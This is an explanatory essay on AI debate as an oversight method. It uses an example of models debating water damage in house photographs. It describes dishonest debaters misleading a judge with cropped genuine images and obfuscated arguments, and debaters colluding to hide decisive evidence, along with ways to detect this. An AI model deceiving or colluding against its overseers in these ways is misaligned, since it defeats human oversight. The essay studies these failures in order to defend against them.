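Suppose the debater for answer A cites photo 31 and marks a brown ring above the window. The debater for B replies that the ring is a shadow cast by a lamp. A's debater then cites photo 12, which shows the same ceiling in daylight with the lamp off and the ring still there. The judge opens both photos, which takes 12 seconds at the earlier model's pace, and chooses A.

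In that model, citing photo 31 raises label accuracy from 64 to 88 per cent, but the answer could include that citation without a debate. An opponent is more useful when the citation is misleading.

Suppose instead that the house is undamaged and A invented the stain. A's debater can search all 40 photographs for the shadow that looks most like damage and crop out the lamp that casts it. This brings back the set-size effect, even though the judge opens only one photograph. With a d′ of 3, a judge who uses the cut-off for a single photograph will accept 87 per cent of invented stains, and one who uses the cut-off for 40 will recognise only 49 per cent of real stains. When a debater is dishonest, debate can therefore save the judge time without making the judgement easier.

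B's debater can solve this by citing a second photograph of the same ceiling. If both photographs must exceed the single-photograph cut-off, the judge accepts 83 per cent of real stains (0.91²) and about 4 per cent of invented ones (0.87 × 0.05). These figures assume that the second photograph gives independent evidence, which it does not if the same beam casts the same shadow in both.

If no other photograph shows that ceiling, the software should at least display the full image beside the crop. Requiring the models to tell the truth is not enough, because the crop is a genuine part of the photograph. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) argues more generally that the framing of truthful evidence can change how a judge interprets it.

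### When the honest debater also misses the stain

Suppose answer A mentions a stained ceiling without giving a photo number, and the debater defending it finds the stain 70 per cent of the time. When the debater finds it, the label is correct 88 per cent of the time. When the debater cites nothing, A looks false, and the judge might choose it 10 per cent of the time. Overall accuracy is 0.7 × 0.88 + 0.3 × 0.10 = 0.65, barely above the 0.64 of an annotator working alone.

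If the judge searches for two minutes whenever the debater cites nothing, accuracy rises to 0.75, provided that the judge and the debater do not tend to miss the same stains. If both summaries leave out the stain, the debaters may have nothing to dispute about water damage. Adhikari and Lapata held debates only on questions where the models gave different answers, so their method would skip such an omission.

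### Claims that depend on many photographs

Kovařík and Carey analysed debates in which each side can reveal N facts. They proved that such a debate favours the truth if the answer depends on at most N facts, but can fail completely if it depends on N + 1. One of their examples is a claim that is true only if many facts all hold, such as "none of the 40 photographs shows damage". The honest side has to reveal all the facts, which the other side can make harder just by not helping.

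A judge can get around this by asking the opponent to name a photograph that shows damage. Suppose half of the houses are damaged, and the opponent finds the damage in 70 per cent of those and never cites a false example. If it names no photograph, the probability that the house is undamaged rises from 50 per cent to 1 / (1 + 0.3), or 77 per cent.

Debaters can settle a count by repeatedly halving the set, as Irving and colleagues show for counting prime numbers. The debater who says there are three bedrooms states how many first appear in photos 1 to 20 and how many in photos 21 to 40. The opponent disputes one half, the debater divides it again, and after at most six divisions one photo remains. The judge then checks whether it shows a bedroom that no earlier photo shows. If a debater says that the same room appears in photo 9, the judge compares the two. Reviewers who each count the bedrooms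 in their own share of the photos have no such way to resolve duplicates.

Claims that rest on many weak signs are harder to settle by debate. Kovařík and Carey represent independent pieces of evidence as additions to the log-odds, ln[p / (1 − p)], where p is the probability the judge gives to a claim. Suppose a judge starts undecided about whether the owners have neglected a house. Thirty photographs show slight wear, and each adds 0.2. Three show recent repairs, and each subtracts 1. The total is 6 − 3 = 3, which makes neglect 95 per cent likely. But if each debater can show only three photographs, the total is 0.6 − 3 = −2.4, and the judge wrongly puts the probability of neglect at 8 per cent, even though both debaters have told the truth.

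The debater could instead claim that 30 photographs show wear and let the opponent challenge the count. Relying on the opponent's challenge works less well when the argument has many connected steps. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* describes the problem of obfuscated arguments, in which a dishonest debater makes an argument so long and complicated that the honest debater cannot rebut it briefly.

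### Debaters that cooperate

Debate depends on the two models remaining opponents. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) assume this in their debate experiments, but note that advanced models might work together to deceive the judge. Two such debaters could argue at length about the colour of a front door and never mention a photo that would change the judge's decision. Rewarding each model when the other loses should discourage collusion but does not guarantee that they will compete.

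The judge would see much the same debate if both models had overlooked the stain, which is more likely when they are copies of one model. Developers could distinguish the two cases by using photographs whose defects they know. They would ask each model to list the defects outside a debate, then check whether it cites them in debates where they would help it win. A model has not overlooked the stain if it lists it when asked outside a debate but repeatedly fails to use it against an opponent.
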